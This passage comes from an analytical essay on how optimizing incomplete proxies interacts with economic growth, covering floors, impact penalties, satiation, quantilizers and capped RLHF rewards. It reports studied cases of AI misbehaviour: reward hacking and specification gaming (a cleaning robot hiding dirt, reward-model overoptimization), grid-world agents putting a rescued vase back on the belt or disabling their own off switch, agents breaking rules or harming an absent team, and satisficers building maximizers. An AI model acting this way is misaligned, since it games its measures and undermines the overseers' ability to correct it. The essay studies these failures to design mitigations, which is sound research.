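But the estimates vary by type of benefit. For spiritual and religious values, willingness to pay rises by 0.87 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. The standard error is 0.19, which gives an interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.2 and allows elasticities of substitution on both sides of 1. Drupp and colleagues write that the interval for forests also extends past 1, but the estimate of 0.66 and standard error of 0.14 in their table would put its upper end at about 0.93.

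A larger problem is that the surveys measured small changes. On average, people were willing to pay $164 a year out of incomes of about $38,000. Where a study offered several levels of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the one closest to current conditions. That choice makes sense for pricing a new park, but the optimizer in the model takes an attribute to its minimum. Someone might accept slightly dirtier air for a higher salary but refuse unbreathable air at any salary. If so, the elasticity falls as the attribute does, and an estimate from current conditions will make growth look more protective than it is.

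The surveys also cover only benefits from nature. To find out which row of the table applies to community well-being or personal autonomy, researchers would need similar evidence for those attributes, ideally from people who already have very little of them.

Philosophers have argued for poor substitution on other grounds. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that one serious flaw can destroy most of it. They describe how a rich, free and peaceful society could still go badly wrong, for example by mistreating digital minds or having a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. They contrast this with an "easygoing liberalism", on which material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough. Someone who holds that view would expect growth to solve most of the problem.

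Their argument bears mainly on ideal loss, since they compare futures with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Measured by the geometric mean (the square root of the product), the landing point is worth 60 percent of the best state on a budget of 10, but only 38 percent on a budget of 26, when people have just regained their starting level. Treating value as a product therefore shows how a society could grow steadily better off while achieving a shrinking share of what it could have, but it doesn't show that people will be worse off than they are today.

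### A proxy that names everything

A designer might try to avoid the problem by naming every attribute in the proxy. The restaurant agent in the previous section showed that this can fail, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove when it can. They call such proxies tradeoff proxies, because they can exchange one attribute for another at different rates than true utility does. If the feasible set is bounded, the following two statements are equivalent:

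1. Some tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic, meaning that any sufficiently powerful optimizer of it brings expected true utility down to η or lower.
2. Some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

The optimizer can land on the worst state on the frontier, and the proof constructs a proxy that leads it there. Any feasible state with more of one attribute than a frontier state has less of another, so a surface can be bent around the feasible set to touch it only at the chosen frontier state. This surface is a contour of a proxy that rises with every attribute and has its highest feasible value at that state.

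Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. If we assumed that training favors simple proxies, they add, changing the definition of "simple" could make the resulting probability arbitrarily large or small. Naming every attribute does help the designer, because the optimizer then ends on the frontier, where the worst state is usually better than the worst feasible state overall.

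In the example of happiness and beauty, the worst states on the frontier are its two ends, where one attribute is at zero. If the proxy omits beauty, the optimizer lands at one of these ends. Growth therefore improves the worst state and the landing point equally, from 4.25 on a budget of 20 to 6 on a budget of 65.

A proxy that leaves beauty at zero on one frontier may not do so on a larger one. Suppose the proxy is 19x + y, which includes beauty but gives happiness 19 times the weight. The optimizer then spends 19/20 of the budget on happiness and 1/20 on beauty. On a budget of 20, beauty gets one unit of budget, which leaves it at zero. On a budget of 65 it gets 3.25 units and rises to 1.7, and on a budget of 1,000 it rises to 5.6. Ideal loss is 2.4 in all three cases, so here a fixed error in the weights does no more damage as the economy grows. If the proxy omits beauty altogether, ideal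 loss grows with the economy, from 2.4 to 4.0 and then to 8.0.

This happens because each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty as happiness rises, until a little more beauty raises even a heavily biased proxy by more than the lost happiness lowers it. On the straight frontier, x + y = B, the trade-off is always one for one. Maximizing 2x + y there always gives y = 1, exactly as if the proxy had omitted y, and if people's utility is the harmonic mean of x and y, it never exceeds 2.

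Growth can also make a proxy's weights wrong over time. Drupp and colleagues estimate that benefits from nature become about 1.7 percent more valuable each year relative to market goods, because the economy grows while nature stagnates or declines. At that rate their relative value doubles in about 41 years, so a proxy that weighted them correctly at first would by then give them half the correct weight.

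Growth can make the worst state on the frontier worse. In the restaurant example, suppose true utility is the sum of meals and customer satisfaction, and the restaurant can reach 5 on both scales at once but can't exceed 5 on either. The frontier is then a single state, worth 10, and every tradeoff proxy leads the agent to it. Now suppose a new supplier lets the restaurant raise meals from 5 to as much as 7, but it loses 2.5 units of satisfaction per extra unit of meals. Every state that was feasible before still is, and the best state is still 5 and 5. But if the proxy gives meals three times the weight of satisfaction, the agent will now choose 7 meals and no satisfaction, and true utility will fall from 10 to 7. The weights were already wrong before the new supplier, but the owner could not have discovered this from the results.

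## Floors under the omitted attributes

The restaurant agent gave up all customer satisfaction because its proxy had the wrong weights. A floor under satisfaction would have limited the damage even with those weights. With a floor of 4, the agent would have stopped at 5.4 meals and 4 units of satisfaction, for a true utility of 9.4 instead of 7. To set the floor, the owner would have needed to know how much satisfaction was enough, but not how many meals a unit of it was worth.

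A floor can also protect an attribute that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the minimum bᵢ as a physical limit, but their proof of Theorem 1 works for any limit the optimizer obeys. So if a rule sets a floor f above bᵢ, the omitted attribute ends at f on every frontier large enough to allow it.

On the straight frontier x + y ≤ B, where the proxy includes x and omits y, a floor of f under y makes the optimizer land at x = B − f and y = f. Growth in B raises x and leaves y unchanged. The floor also makes the physical minimum irrelevant, so an enforced floor under a fish stock still holds after sonar and large nets arrive.

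Even low floors can raise true utility a lot. Suppose the recommender system has to keep diversity and well-being at 3 or more, half their starting levels. On a budget of 100, revenue and engagement end at about 6.4 each, and true utility is 18.8, compared with 18 at the start and 14.1 without the floors. But each floor protects only its own attribute. If only diversity has a floor, well-being still falls to zero, and true utility ends at 16.5.

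Neth makes a related remark about a case where happiness and beauty both start at 2 and the optimizer leaves people slightly better off. In this case, Neth writes, "the lower bound rescues us". That bound was zero, and a rule that kept beauty at 2 would raise true utility at the landing point from 4.25 to 6.

### What the optimizer would gain from a lower floor

The shadow price of a floor is the amount by which the optimizer's score would rise if the floor were one unit lower. On the straight frontier, the score is the budget minus the floor, B − f, so the shadow price is 1 whatever the budget. As a share of total output, it falls from 1 percent on a budget of 100 to 0.1 percent on a budget of 1,000.

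The share is the figure to use for judging how heavy a burden the floor is, and growth lightens that burden. The incentive to evade the floor depends instead on how the gain from evasion compares with the resources it takes. If evading the floor by one unit uses up half a unit of x, evasion is worthwhile on every frontier, and growth doesn't change the incentive.

Other kinds of growth do change the shadow price. On the recommender's curved frontier, with a floor of 3 under diversity alone, it falls from about 0.37 on a budget of 100 to about 0.18 on a budget of 400, because each extra unit of revenue or engagement uses more of the budget as they rise. Biased growth can raise it. If a new method produces twice as much x from the same resources on the straight frontier, each unit of y that the floor protects could instead become 2 units of x, so the shadow price doubles.

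Designers may penalize the optimizer for cutting an attribute instead of forbidding the cut. A penalty of 1.5 points per unit stops the robot from cutting y while the shadow price is 1. Once the new method raises the shadow price to 2, the robot scores higher by cutting y to its minimum and accepting the penalty, though an enforced floor would still hold. The penalty may therefore need to rise with productivity, even if people value y exactly as before.

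### Fixed floors and floors tied to output

A fixed floor protects a shrinking share of a growing economy's output. With f at 10, y makes up 10 percent of output on a budget of 100 but only 1 percent on a budget of 1,000. A rule that y must be at least 10 percent of output would lift y from 10 to 100. A proxy optimizer under this rule raises an omitted attribute as the economy grows, but only because the rule requires it.

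Whether the difference matters depends on how well x replaces y. The table uses the three simplest utility functions from the discussion of substitution.

| True utility | Budget 100, either rule | Budget 1,000, floor fixed at 10 | Budget 1,000, 10 percent rule | Best state on budget 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x and y | 50 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 99.5 | 300 | 500 |
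| Harmonic mean | 18 | 19.8 | 180 | 500 |

If x and y are perfect substitutes, people have no reason to prefer either rule. With the harmonic mean, a tenfold increase in output raises true utility by only a tenth under the fixed floor, but tenfold under the 10 percent rule. Utility under the 10 percent rule is still well below that of the best state, because 10 percent is too low a share.

The designer can write the linked rule in terms of x, which the proxy already measures, by requiring y to be at least a ninth of x. But the rule has two drawbacks. First, the optimizer, or whoever owns it, would have more to gain from removing the rule as the economy grew. If y could fall to zero without a floor, abolishing a fixed floor of 10 would free 10 units for x on either budget, while abolishing the 10 percent rule would free 10 units on a budget of 100 and 100 units on a budget of 1,000. Second,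 the linked floor falls in a recession. If output drops from 1,000 to 500, the rule lets y drop from 100 to 50, which is a problem if y is something like drinking water that people need in a certain amount. A designer could require the higher of the fixed floor and the share.

Limits on air pollution are a real-world example of floors, since they set a minimum for air quality. Like them, the floors in the model limit only how far the optimizer can reduce an omitted attribute, and do not cap the proxy.

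### A robot that holds everything else constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule, under which the robot must keep every omitted attribute at exactly its starting value. They call such a robot impact-minimizing. The designer gives it a proxy equal to true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. They state in Proposition 2 that the proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can visit, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people.

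The proof is a single substitution, and a NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called the proposition "more a definition than a theorem". The hard part is getting a robot to obey the rule. Still, the result doesn't depend on the budget, so it holds on every frontier. If the robot obeys the rule and raises its proxy, growth can't turn that gain into a loss.

The recommender shows how much this rule secures and how much it gives up. With diversity and well-being held at 6, and revenue and engagement weighted equally, true utility at the landing point is:

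- 19.5 on a budget of 100, where the best state is worth 20
- 37.6 on a budget of 400, where the best state is worth 40
- 152.9 on a budget of 10,000, where the best state is worth 200.

Without the rule, the last figure would be 141.4. The freeze is nearly ideal at first because the starting levels of diversity and well-being are close to the best for that budget. As the economy grows, people would want more of both, but the robot doesn't provide more of either.

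The other reviewer made a stronger objection, that such a robot would have to keep cutting back a growing tree. The reviewer concluded that the method is "only applicable in a static environment" where the robot is the only source of change. The reviewer later wrote that the authors' response hadn't really addressed this concern, and that keeping omitted attributes constant might be a bad idea even if it were easy.

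The objection is especially serious in a growing economy, because growth lets other people improve things that the proxy leaves out. For example, volunteers might use better software to improve the community on the recommender's platform, and a freeze would require the robot to undo their work. A freeze therefore blocks gains as well as losses, including gains that require nothing from the robot.

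Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their assumptions, the robot can reach the best feasible state if the human gives it a new proxy at regular intervals (Proposition 5). Each proxy names the attributes that currently add the most and the least true utility per unit of budget, and the robot trades these against each other while holding the rest constant. Neth replies that the human would have to be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

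### Forbidding only decreases

One reply to the tree objection is to set a floor under each omitted attribute at its starting level, so the robot can let the attribute rise but can't lower it. The robot then no longer has to cut the tree, which answers the objection as the reviewer stated it.

A floor doesn't preserve the gains from growth. Suppose the floor for y is set at its starting value of 5, and other people raise y to 8. A complete optimizer lands exactly on the floor, so it will take the 3 extra units as soon as it can use them for x. If a tree has grown, for example, the robot will cut it back to its original height if it has a use for the wood. The designer could keep the floor at y's highest level so far. But then, if y starts to fall for some other reason, the robot has to stop the fall, whether or not people want it to.

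Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested similar choices on simulated agents in small grid worlds. The agents received a reward for a task, minus a penalty for side effects. Most penalties measured how far an agent's options, such as the states it could still reach, had changed from a baseline. Some counted only reductions, and others counted all changes.

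In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with these penalties took the sushi off the belt to keep the person from eating it, which would be irreversible. Counting only reductions made little difference. The baseline caused this behavior, because it meant the agent would be penalized for a change that someone else was about to make.

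Krakovna and colleagues also tried comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This removed the incentive to interfere with the sushi but created an incentive to undo the agent's own work. In another test, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Penalizing only irreversible reductions in options prevented this, which gives some support to forbidding only decreases. On a different test, however, agents penalized only for reductions disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing all changes can discourage desirable ones.

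The baseline that did best compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, the robot could not leave the tree shorter than it would have been without the robot's latest action. The tree could grow and the robot could not harvest the growth, but it would not have to keep a dying tree alive. This is the best version of the reply, but it protects only the improvements that other people or natural processes make, so a robot that controls the new resources still has no reason to plant a tree.

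The method also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. Their exact measure also requires computing which states the agent can reach from which others, and they say this is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world.

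### Naming what the floor protects

Designers can't put a floor under an attribute that nobody can name or measure, and this is often why they omitted it in the first place. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". A measurable stand-in doesn't fully solve this. If the recommender's floor under diversity counts the topics on a user's screen, the robot can meet it with one dull post per topic, and the diversity that users value still has no floor.

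Recent experiments suggest that penalties work well when people can state a rule and check it. *RLVP* (2026) trained AI agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned the tasks but broke the rules. A separate penalty reduced violations to nearly zero while task success stayed high.

The harm can be larger when the side effect falls on someone outside the task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favors for each other, some of which can harm an absent team. Among favors designed as traps, a penalty for that harm reduced its rate from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The penalty also reduced the share of favors agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the added safety came from cooperating less. Much of the harm remained even though the researchers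 knew exactly whom they wanted to protect.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows how much can depend on a complete list of the omitted attributes. A cleaning robot in a grid world can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its proxy is the number of squares that look clean. Trained on the proxy alone, the robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a 2-point penalty for hiding dirt, which gains only 1 point on the proxy, and for still holding dirt at the end. With these penalties, the robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

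Osei proves that in this world the gain in the proxy always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalized acts, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between the proxy and the true objective. This holds only because Osei had identified both ways to cheat. The evidence for the penalty is also modest. Osei tested one fixed layout, and the new robot ended with a third piece of dirt undelivered, which counts as cheating by Osei's own definition. Training also relied on demonstrations of honest cleaning, and when an earlier version accidentally overwrote them, performance fell back toward the first robot's.

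Designers could instead add rules as they discover what is missing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this during language model training. In creative writing, it introduced a penalty for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" at step 10. This seems reasonable for bad prose, which further training can correct, but it is much less useful for a fish stock that has already collapsed, since designers add the floor only after the optimizer has exploited its absence.

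A more ambitious approach is to infer the floor from people who respect it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from demonstrations by careful experts. Their program learns how the environment responds to actions, then generates similar behavior that would have earned more reward. It treats an expert's passing up that reward as evidence of a constraint. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked better than earlier methods on simulated robots. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also learn from safe demonstrations, in settings where the learner can't observe how severe a violation is.

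This works without anyone naming the omitted attribute, but only if someone is already protecting it. Growth adds a further difficulty because, under the optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use, a constraint has a positive shadow price only where it binds, meaning where it holds the expert back. Fishermen with hand lines can't reach deep-water fish, so they leave them alone whether or not they would choose to spare them. Their behavior therefore gives no evidence of how many of those fish a fleet with sonar should leave in the sea.

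## Proxies that can be satisfied

Unlike a floor, which protects only the attributes someone has thought to name, a proxy that stops rising at some level works without a list of omitted attributes. An optimizer that has reached that level gains nothing by taking resources from anything else. The proof that omitted attributes end at their minimum assumes that the proxy never stops rising.

### Three ranges of the budget

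In the earlier example with the straight frontier x + y ≤ B, the proxy depends only on x, the minimum for y is 1, and both attributes start at 5. If the proxy equals x up to 20 and stays at 20 for larger x, the optimizer needs a budget of 21 to maximize it, with y at its minimum.

- If B is below 21, the optimizer can't reach satiation and lands at x = B − 1 and y = 1, as before.
- If B is exactly 21, it lands at x = 20 and y = 1. No other feasible state scores 20, so the corner still holds.
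- If B is above 21, every feasible state with x at 20 or more has the same top score, and y can be anywhere from 1 to B − 20.

Above 21, extra x no longer raises the score, so the proof fails. In the table, true utility is the geometric mean of x and y, so the starting state is worth 5.

| Budget | Possible values of y | True utility where the optimizer may land | Without satiation | Best state |
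|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 21 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 26 | 1 to 6 | 4.5 to 11 | 5 | 13 |
| 40 | 1 to 20 | 4.5 to 20 | 6.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 to 80 | 4.5 to 50 | 9.9 | 50 |

With a budget of 40 or more, the best feasible state is among those the optimizer is indifferent between, so growth could in principle reduce ideal loss to zero. But the optimizer may also stop at x = 20 and y = 1 and leave the rest of the budget unspent, which is worse for people than where they started. With a budget of 100, an optimizer with a proxy that can't be satisfied would have given them 9.9. Once the proxy is satisfied, the optimizer stops pushing y down, but it also stops producing the extra x that might have made up for the lost y.

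So the outcome depends on how the optimizer breaks ties. The efficient robot stays as close to the starting state as its score allows. Once x reaches 20, it puts the rest of the budget into y until y is back at 5, which takes a total budget of 25. On larger budgets, it leaves y at 5. A robot that stops when x reaches 20 leaves y where it is, which is probably at the minimum after years of slow growth. Even then, other people can raise y and the robot has no reason to lower it again, and a depleted fish stock can recover if any fish are left.

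Growth can therefore end the pressure by itself, though perhaps not soon. A budget of 10 that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 25 years to reach 21. Biased growth can end the pressure much sooner. If a new method produces twice as much x from the same resources, 20 units of x take only 10 units of budget, and the pressure ends after about 3 years.

All of this assumes a fixed target. If managers respond to growth by raising the target, say from 20 by the same 3 percent a year, the budget never reaches it and y stays at its minimum.

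### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Giving a proxy diminishing returns, as economists usually do when they model the value of money, doesn't change where its optimizer lands. The state with the most x also has the most log x, so an optimizer of log x lands in the same corner as an optimizer of x.

A limit on the score doesn't help either if the score only approaches it. The proxy 1 − e^(−x), for example, never reaches 1. On a budget of 100, moving the last available unit from y to x raises this proxy by about 2 × 10^(−43). A complete optimizer still makes the move, though a real one would surely miss so small a gain.

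Diminishing returns do matter when the objective also includes a penalty for producing more. Suppose the optimizer's score is log x minus 0.02 for each unit of x, perhaps because running the machines is a nuisance. The score peaks at x = 50, and above a budget of 51, extra resources can't raise it. If the score were x minus 0.02 for each unit, the optimizer would keep increasing x however large the budget became.

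### An agent that is never sure

The main objection to relying on satiation is that a real agent can't be certain it has reached the target. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are ten to stopping.

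The same thing happens on the straight frontier. Suppose the true amount of x differs from the amount the optimizer aims for by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and the optimizer maximizes the probability that x is at least 20. Without the error, aiming for 20 would fully satisfy the proxy, but with it the probability keeps rising as the optimizer aims higher and never reaches 100 percent. On a budget of 30, the optimizer cuts y from 5 to 1 because that raises the chance of success from 99.4 percent to more than 99.999 percent. On a budget of 40, the risk of failure with y at 5 is only about 3 in 100 trillion, and the optimizer still cuts y to reduce it.

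The objection holds only if errors have no upper limit. If the error could never exceed 4, aiming for 24 would make success certain, and the pressure would end above a budget of 25. Such a limit may be realistic for a machine that fills bottles, but it's less realistic for an agent that can also doubt its sensors and its memory.

One reply is satisficing, which means making the agent accept any plan that is good enough. If a 95 percent chance of success is enough, the agent has to aim for about 23.3 units of x, and above a budget of about 24.3 it is again indifferent between many states. Stuart Armstrong answered this idea with a 2011 post titled "Satisficers want to become maximisers", which is listed in GreaterWrong's *Satisficer*, an index of posts on the subject. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that a satisficer might build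 a maximizer because maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice.

"Want" seems too strong for the agent in the example, which is indifferent between all acceptable plans. But one of those plans is to hand the whole budget to a maximizer of x, and if the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, this one has a good chance of being first because it is short and simple. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent chooses. Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015 with posts on satisficers' undefined behavior and on how to define a limited satisficer.

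*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes a different kind of goal, which is to make the expected value of a variable equal a given target. An agent whose goal is an expected x of exactly 20 gains nothing from a safety margin, because only the average counts. This seems to answer the paperclip example, but it still doesn't specify what the agent should do with y.

### Quantilizers

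Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits optimization without any target. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent.

Suppose that people with a budget of 100 spend between 20 and 60 on y, spread evenly over that range, and the rest on x. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of these choices, ranked by x, will set y between 20 and 24. If people keep the same proportions on a budget of 1,000, it will set y between 200 and 240. Growth then raises y, even though the proxy omits it and nobody has named it, because the quantilizer samples from the choices of people who look after it.

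Taylor also proved a limit on the harm. MIRI reports that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent is at most 10 times that from relying on the ordinary distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1 percent. This is because picking from the top tenth makes any given action at most 10 times as likely. If 1 manager in 1,000 would cut y to its minimum, the first quantilizer does so with a probability of 1 in 100 and the second with a probability of 1 in 10, while a maximizer always does. The same limit applies to the chance that a quantilizer builds a maximizer, which stays low as long as people rarely build one.

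A 1 in 100 chance is still high if the choice comes up every year and the damage is permanent. Over a century, the chance of at least one such cut would be about 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the human managers. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The bound also depends on ordinary actions being fairly harmless. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make. This is plausible for strange failures, but much less so for something like air pollution, which people cause by ordinary driving and heating, and can cause more of as the economy grows. Quantilization is mostly theoretical for now. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer more as a tool for exploring these problems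 than as a design someone could build.

### Workers on a fixed wage

Economists found a case for satiation much earlier, while studying pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, even where an employer could measure and reward output.

In their model of home remodeling, a contractor divides time between two activities. One is measurable, such as finishing on schedule. The other covers things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner values but can't measure. An hour of either activity is equally tiring. The contractor in the model enjoys working up to some limit, so a fixed wage still gets some work done. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured activity gets no time.

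Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract then contains no bonus:

1. With any positive bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns money and an hour of courtesy earns none. The contractor moves every hour to speed, and the job is worth nothing.
2. With a penalty for speed, the contractor spends no time on speed and also works less in total.
3. With a fixed wage, the contractor works up to the limit and doesn't care how the hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for the most useful division.

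Any bonus, however small, leads to the corner solution for the same reason that log x does. The fixed wage is like a proxy satisfied from the start, and the homeowner's instructions break the tie. The proof doesn't depend on how much an hour of work produces. Better tools therefore make a contractor on a fixed wage better at both activities, while a contractor with a bonus uses them only to finish sooner.

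Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence fits this picture without really testing it. Contracts for commercial construction often reward timely completion, and contracts for home remodeling rarely do. They think this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality, but acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. In the model, the difference is that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a reason to look after it.

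The result relies on a worker who does something useful without a bonus and follows instructions when indifferent. Holmstrom and Milgrom, for instance, reasonably assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. A program that learns only from differences in its score would learn nothing from a constant score, so its designers have to supply the useful default behavior in some other way.

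### Capped rewards for language models

Developers of language models have such a default, because a model can already write fluent text before they train it to raise a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it further on the score from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Past some point, the answers get worse as their scores rise.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) called this the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, and trained models to go no further. They used GPT-2, already an old model, to continue everyday conversations. It got one reward for wording similar to a reference reply and another for matching that reply's intent. They judged quality by an average of other automatic measures rather than by human ratings.

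They tried several versions of the cap. One maximized the rewards but forbade the model to exceed either proxy point. It did relatively poorly, which they attribute to unstable training. The best version required the model to hit both proxy points and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2. The efficient robot breaks ties the same way. A version that required the rewards only to be at least as high as the proxy points did nearly as well, though one reward kept rising past its proxy point.

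With caps 10 percent lower, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With caps 10 percent higher, the model pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. The best pair of caps also differed from the pair found by studying each reward alone. To find either pair, the designer needs some access to the true measure of quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues list as a weakness of the method.

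Later work applies the same idea in different ways. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a language-model reward. Because the proxy point is uncertain, it measures the point several times and takes the most conservative value. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a threshold when the model answers instead of during training. It treats any response that scores above the threshold on an attribute such as harmlessness as good enough, and suggests using GPT-4's judgments or human feedback to help set the threshold.

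*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of limiting the reward when training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the proxy score and improved the answers. The method it proposes passes the reward through an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens out. On a benchmark that corrects for length, another language model preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the raw reward.

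Training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and once the S-shaped curve is nearly flat, that penalty can outweigh the remaining gain. The curve can therefore be enough even though the argument about diminishing returns implies that it would have to become completely flat, which it never does. Satiation may not explain all of the benefit, which was smaller with a training algorithm that doesn't need to estimate future rewards. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from making those estimates more stable.

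A model trained with one kind of cap, which cut off rewards more than one standard deviation from their running average, won 0 percent of comparisons. This ceiling rises with the average, like a target that managers raise every year. The rising ceiling can't fully explain the failure, because a method that rescaled rewards by their running minimum and maximum, which also move, won 67 percent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists bounded rewards as a remedy, along with limits on how far training may move the model and signals for when to stop.

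A cap measured on one frontier may also not suit a larger one. On the straight frontier, if true utility is the geometric mean, the proxy point is x = 5 on a budget of 10 and x = 50 on a budget of 100. A designer who keeps the old cap of 5 protects y but gets no more x from an economy ten times larger. If the designer measures again and raises the cap to 50, an efficient robot will supply 50 units of x, leave y at its starting level of 5, and leave the other 45 units of budget unused.

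## Omitted attributes that production needs

A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. This is true even if nobody sets a minimum standard for the workers' health and the owner always wants more output. Health and output are complements, meaning that more of the omitted attribute (health) lets the owner produce the named attribute (output) with fewer resources.

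Theorem 1 shows that omitted attributes end at their minimum, but it assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources. It therefore doesn't cover cases where an omitted attribute is also an input to production and lowering it leaves the optimizer with fewer resources.

### An optimizer that needs healthy workers

Suppose a firm divides a budget B between equipment, r, and its workers' health, y, so that r + y = B. Its output is r^0.7 × y^0.3. People value both output and health, but the proxy includes only output.

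On a budget of 100, output is 46.6 when health spending, y, is 10. Moving 10 units from equipment to health raises output to 52.8, and moving another 10 raises it to 54.3. A further 10 would lower it to 53.1, so the optimizer stops at y = 30. This is an interior solution, meaning a landing point with no attribute at its minimum. If y is below 30 percent of the budget, cutting health saves less than the extra equipment needed to maintain output costs, so the cut frees no budget.

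The optimizer chooses y = 0.3B at every budget B, so health rises from 30 on a budget of 100 to 300 on a budget of 1,000, even though its objective gives health no weight. A floor tied to output has the same effect, but here nobody has to name health or enforce a rule.

People would still choose more health than this. At y = 30, moving one more unit of budget to health lowers output by only about 0.01 and adds a whole unit of health. Under any formula where output has a smooth peak, a small increase in y from that peak barely lowers output, so anyone who also values y for its own sake will want more. If true utility is the geometric mean of output and health, people would spend 65 percent of the budget on health.

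| Budget | Health the optimizer chooses | Health people would choose | True utility at the landing point | True utility at the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 65 | 40.4 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 650 | 404 | 523 |

Ideal loss grows from about 12 to about 120 as the economy grows, but the landing point has 77 percent of the best state's value on both budgets. In the earlier example where x and y only competed for resources, that share shrank as the budget grew.

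An attribute can add to output and still end at its minimum. If output were r + 0.5y, a unit of budget spent on equipment would add twice as much output as a unit spent on health, so the firm would keep y at its minimum. An attribute stays above its minimum only if, at that minimum, a unit of budget spent on it adds more to the proxy than a unit spent elsewhere.

The protection also covers only what production uses. A firm that needs healthy workers gains nothing from the health of retired people. Likewise, a company whose recommender system earns more from contented users has a reason to keep them contented enough to come back, but no reason to make them more contented than that.

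### Growth that supplies a substitute

The optimizer still needs y after some kinds of growth. If each unit of resources produces twice as much equipment or health, the effect is the same as doubling the budget, and y doubles. If a better method doubles the output from every combination of inputs, y stays at 0.3B while output doubles.

Growth can also supply machines that do the same job as y. Let m be the budget spent on these machines, so that r + y + m = B and output is r^0.7 × (y + am)^0.3, where a is the work done per unit of budget spent on machines, relative to a unit spent on y. While a is below 1, the optimizer buys no machines and keeps y at 0.3B. Once a is above 1, machines do all of this work at lower cost, and the optimizer cuts y to its minimum however large the budget.

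The machines don't have to be much better. Suppose a is 1.1 and the minimum for y is 1. On a budget of 100, output rises from 54.3 to 55.8, while health falls from 30 to 1. True utility, measured by the geometric mean, falls from 40.4 to 7.5. Increasing the budget tenfold raises it only to 23.6, and the budget has to reach about 2,900 before people are as well off as they were without the machines.

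Past growth in *y* does not help predict this fall. Suppose the budget starts at 100 and *a* at 0.5, and both grow by 3 percent a year. Then *y* rises from 30 to about 59 over 23 years and falls to 1 in year 24.

The drop is this abrupt because the machines are perfect substitutes for y. Let θ be the elasticity of substitution between y and machines in production, as distinct from σ, the elasticity in true utility. If θ is constant and the two inputs have equal weights, the optimizer chooses

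y = 0.3B / (1 + a^(θ−1))

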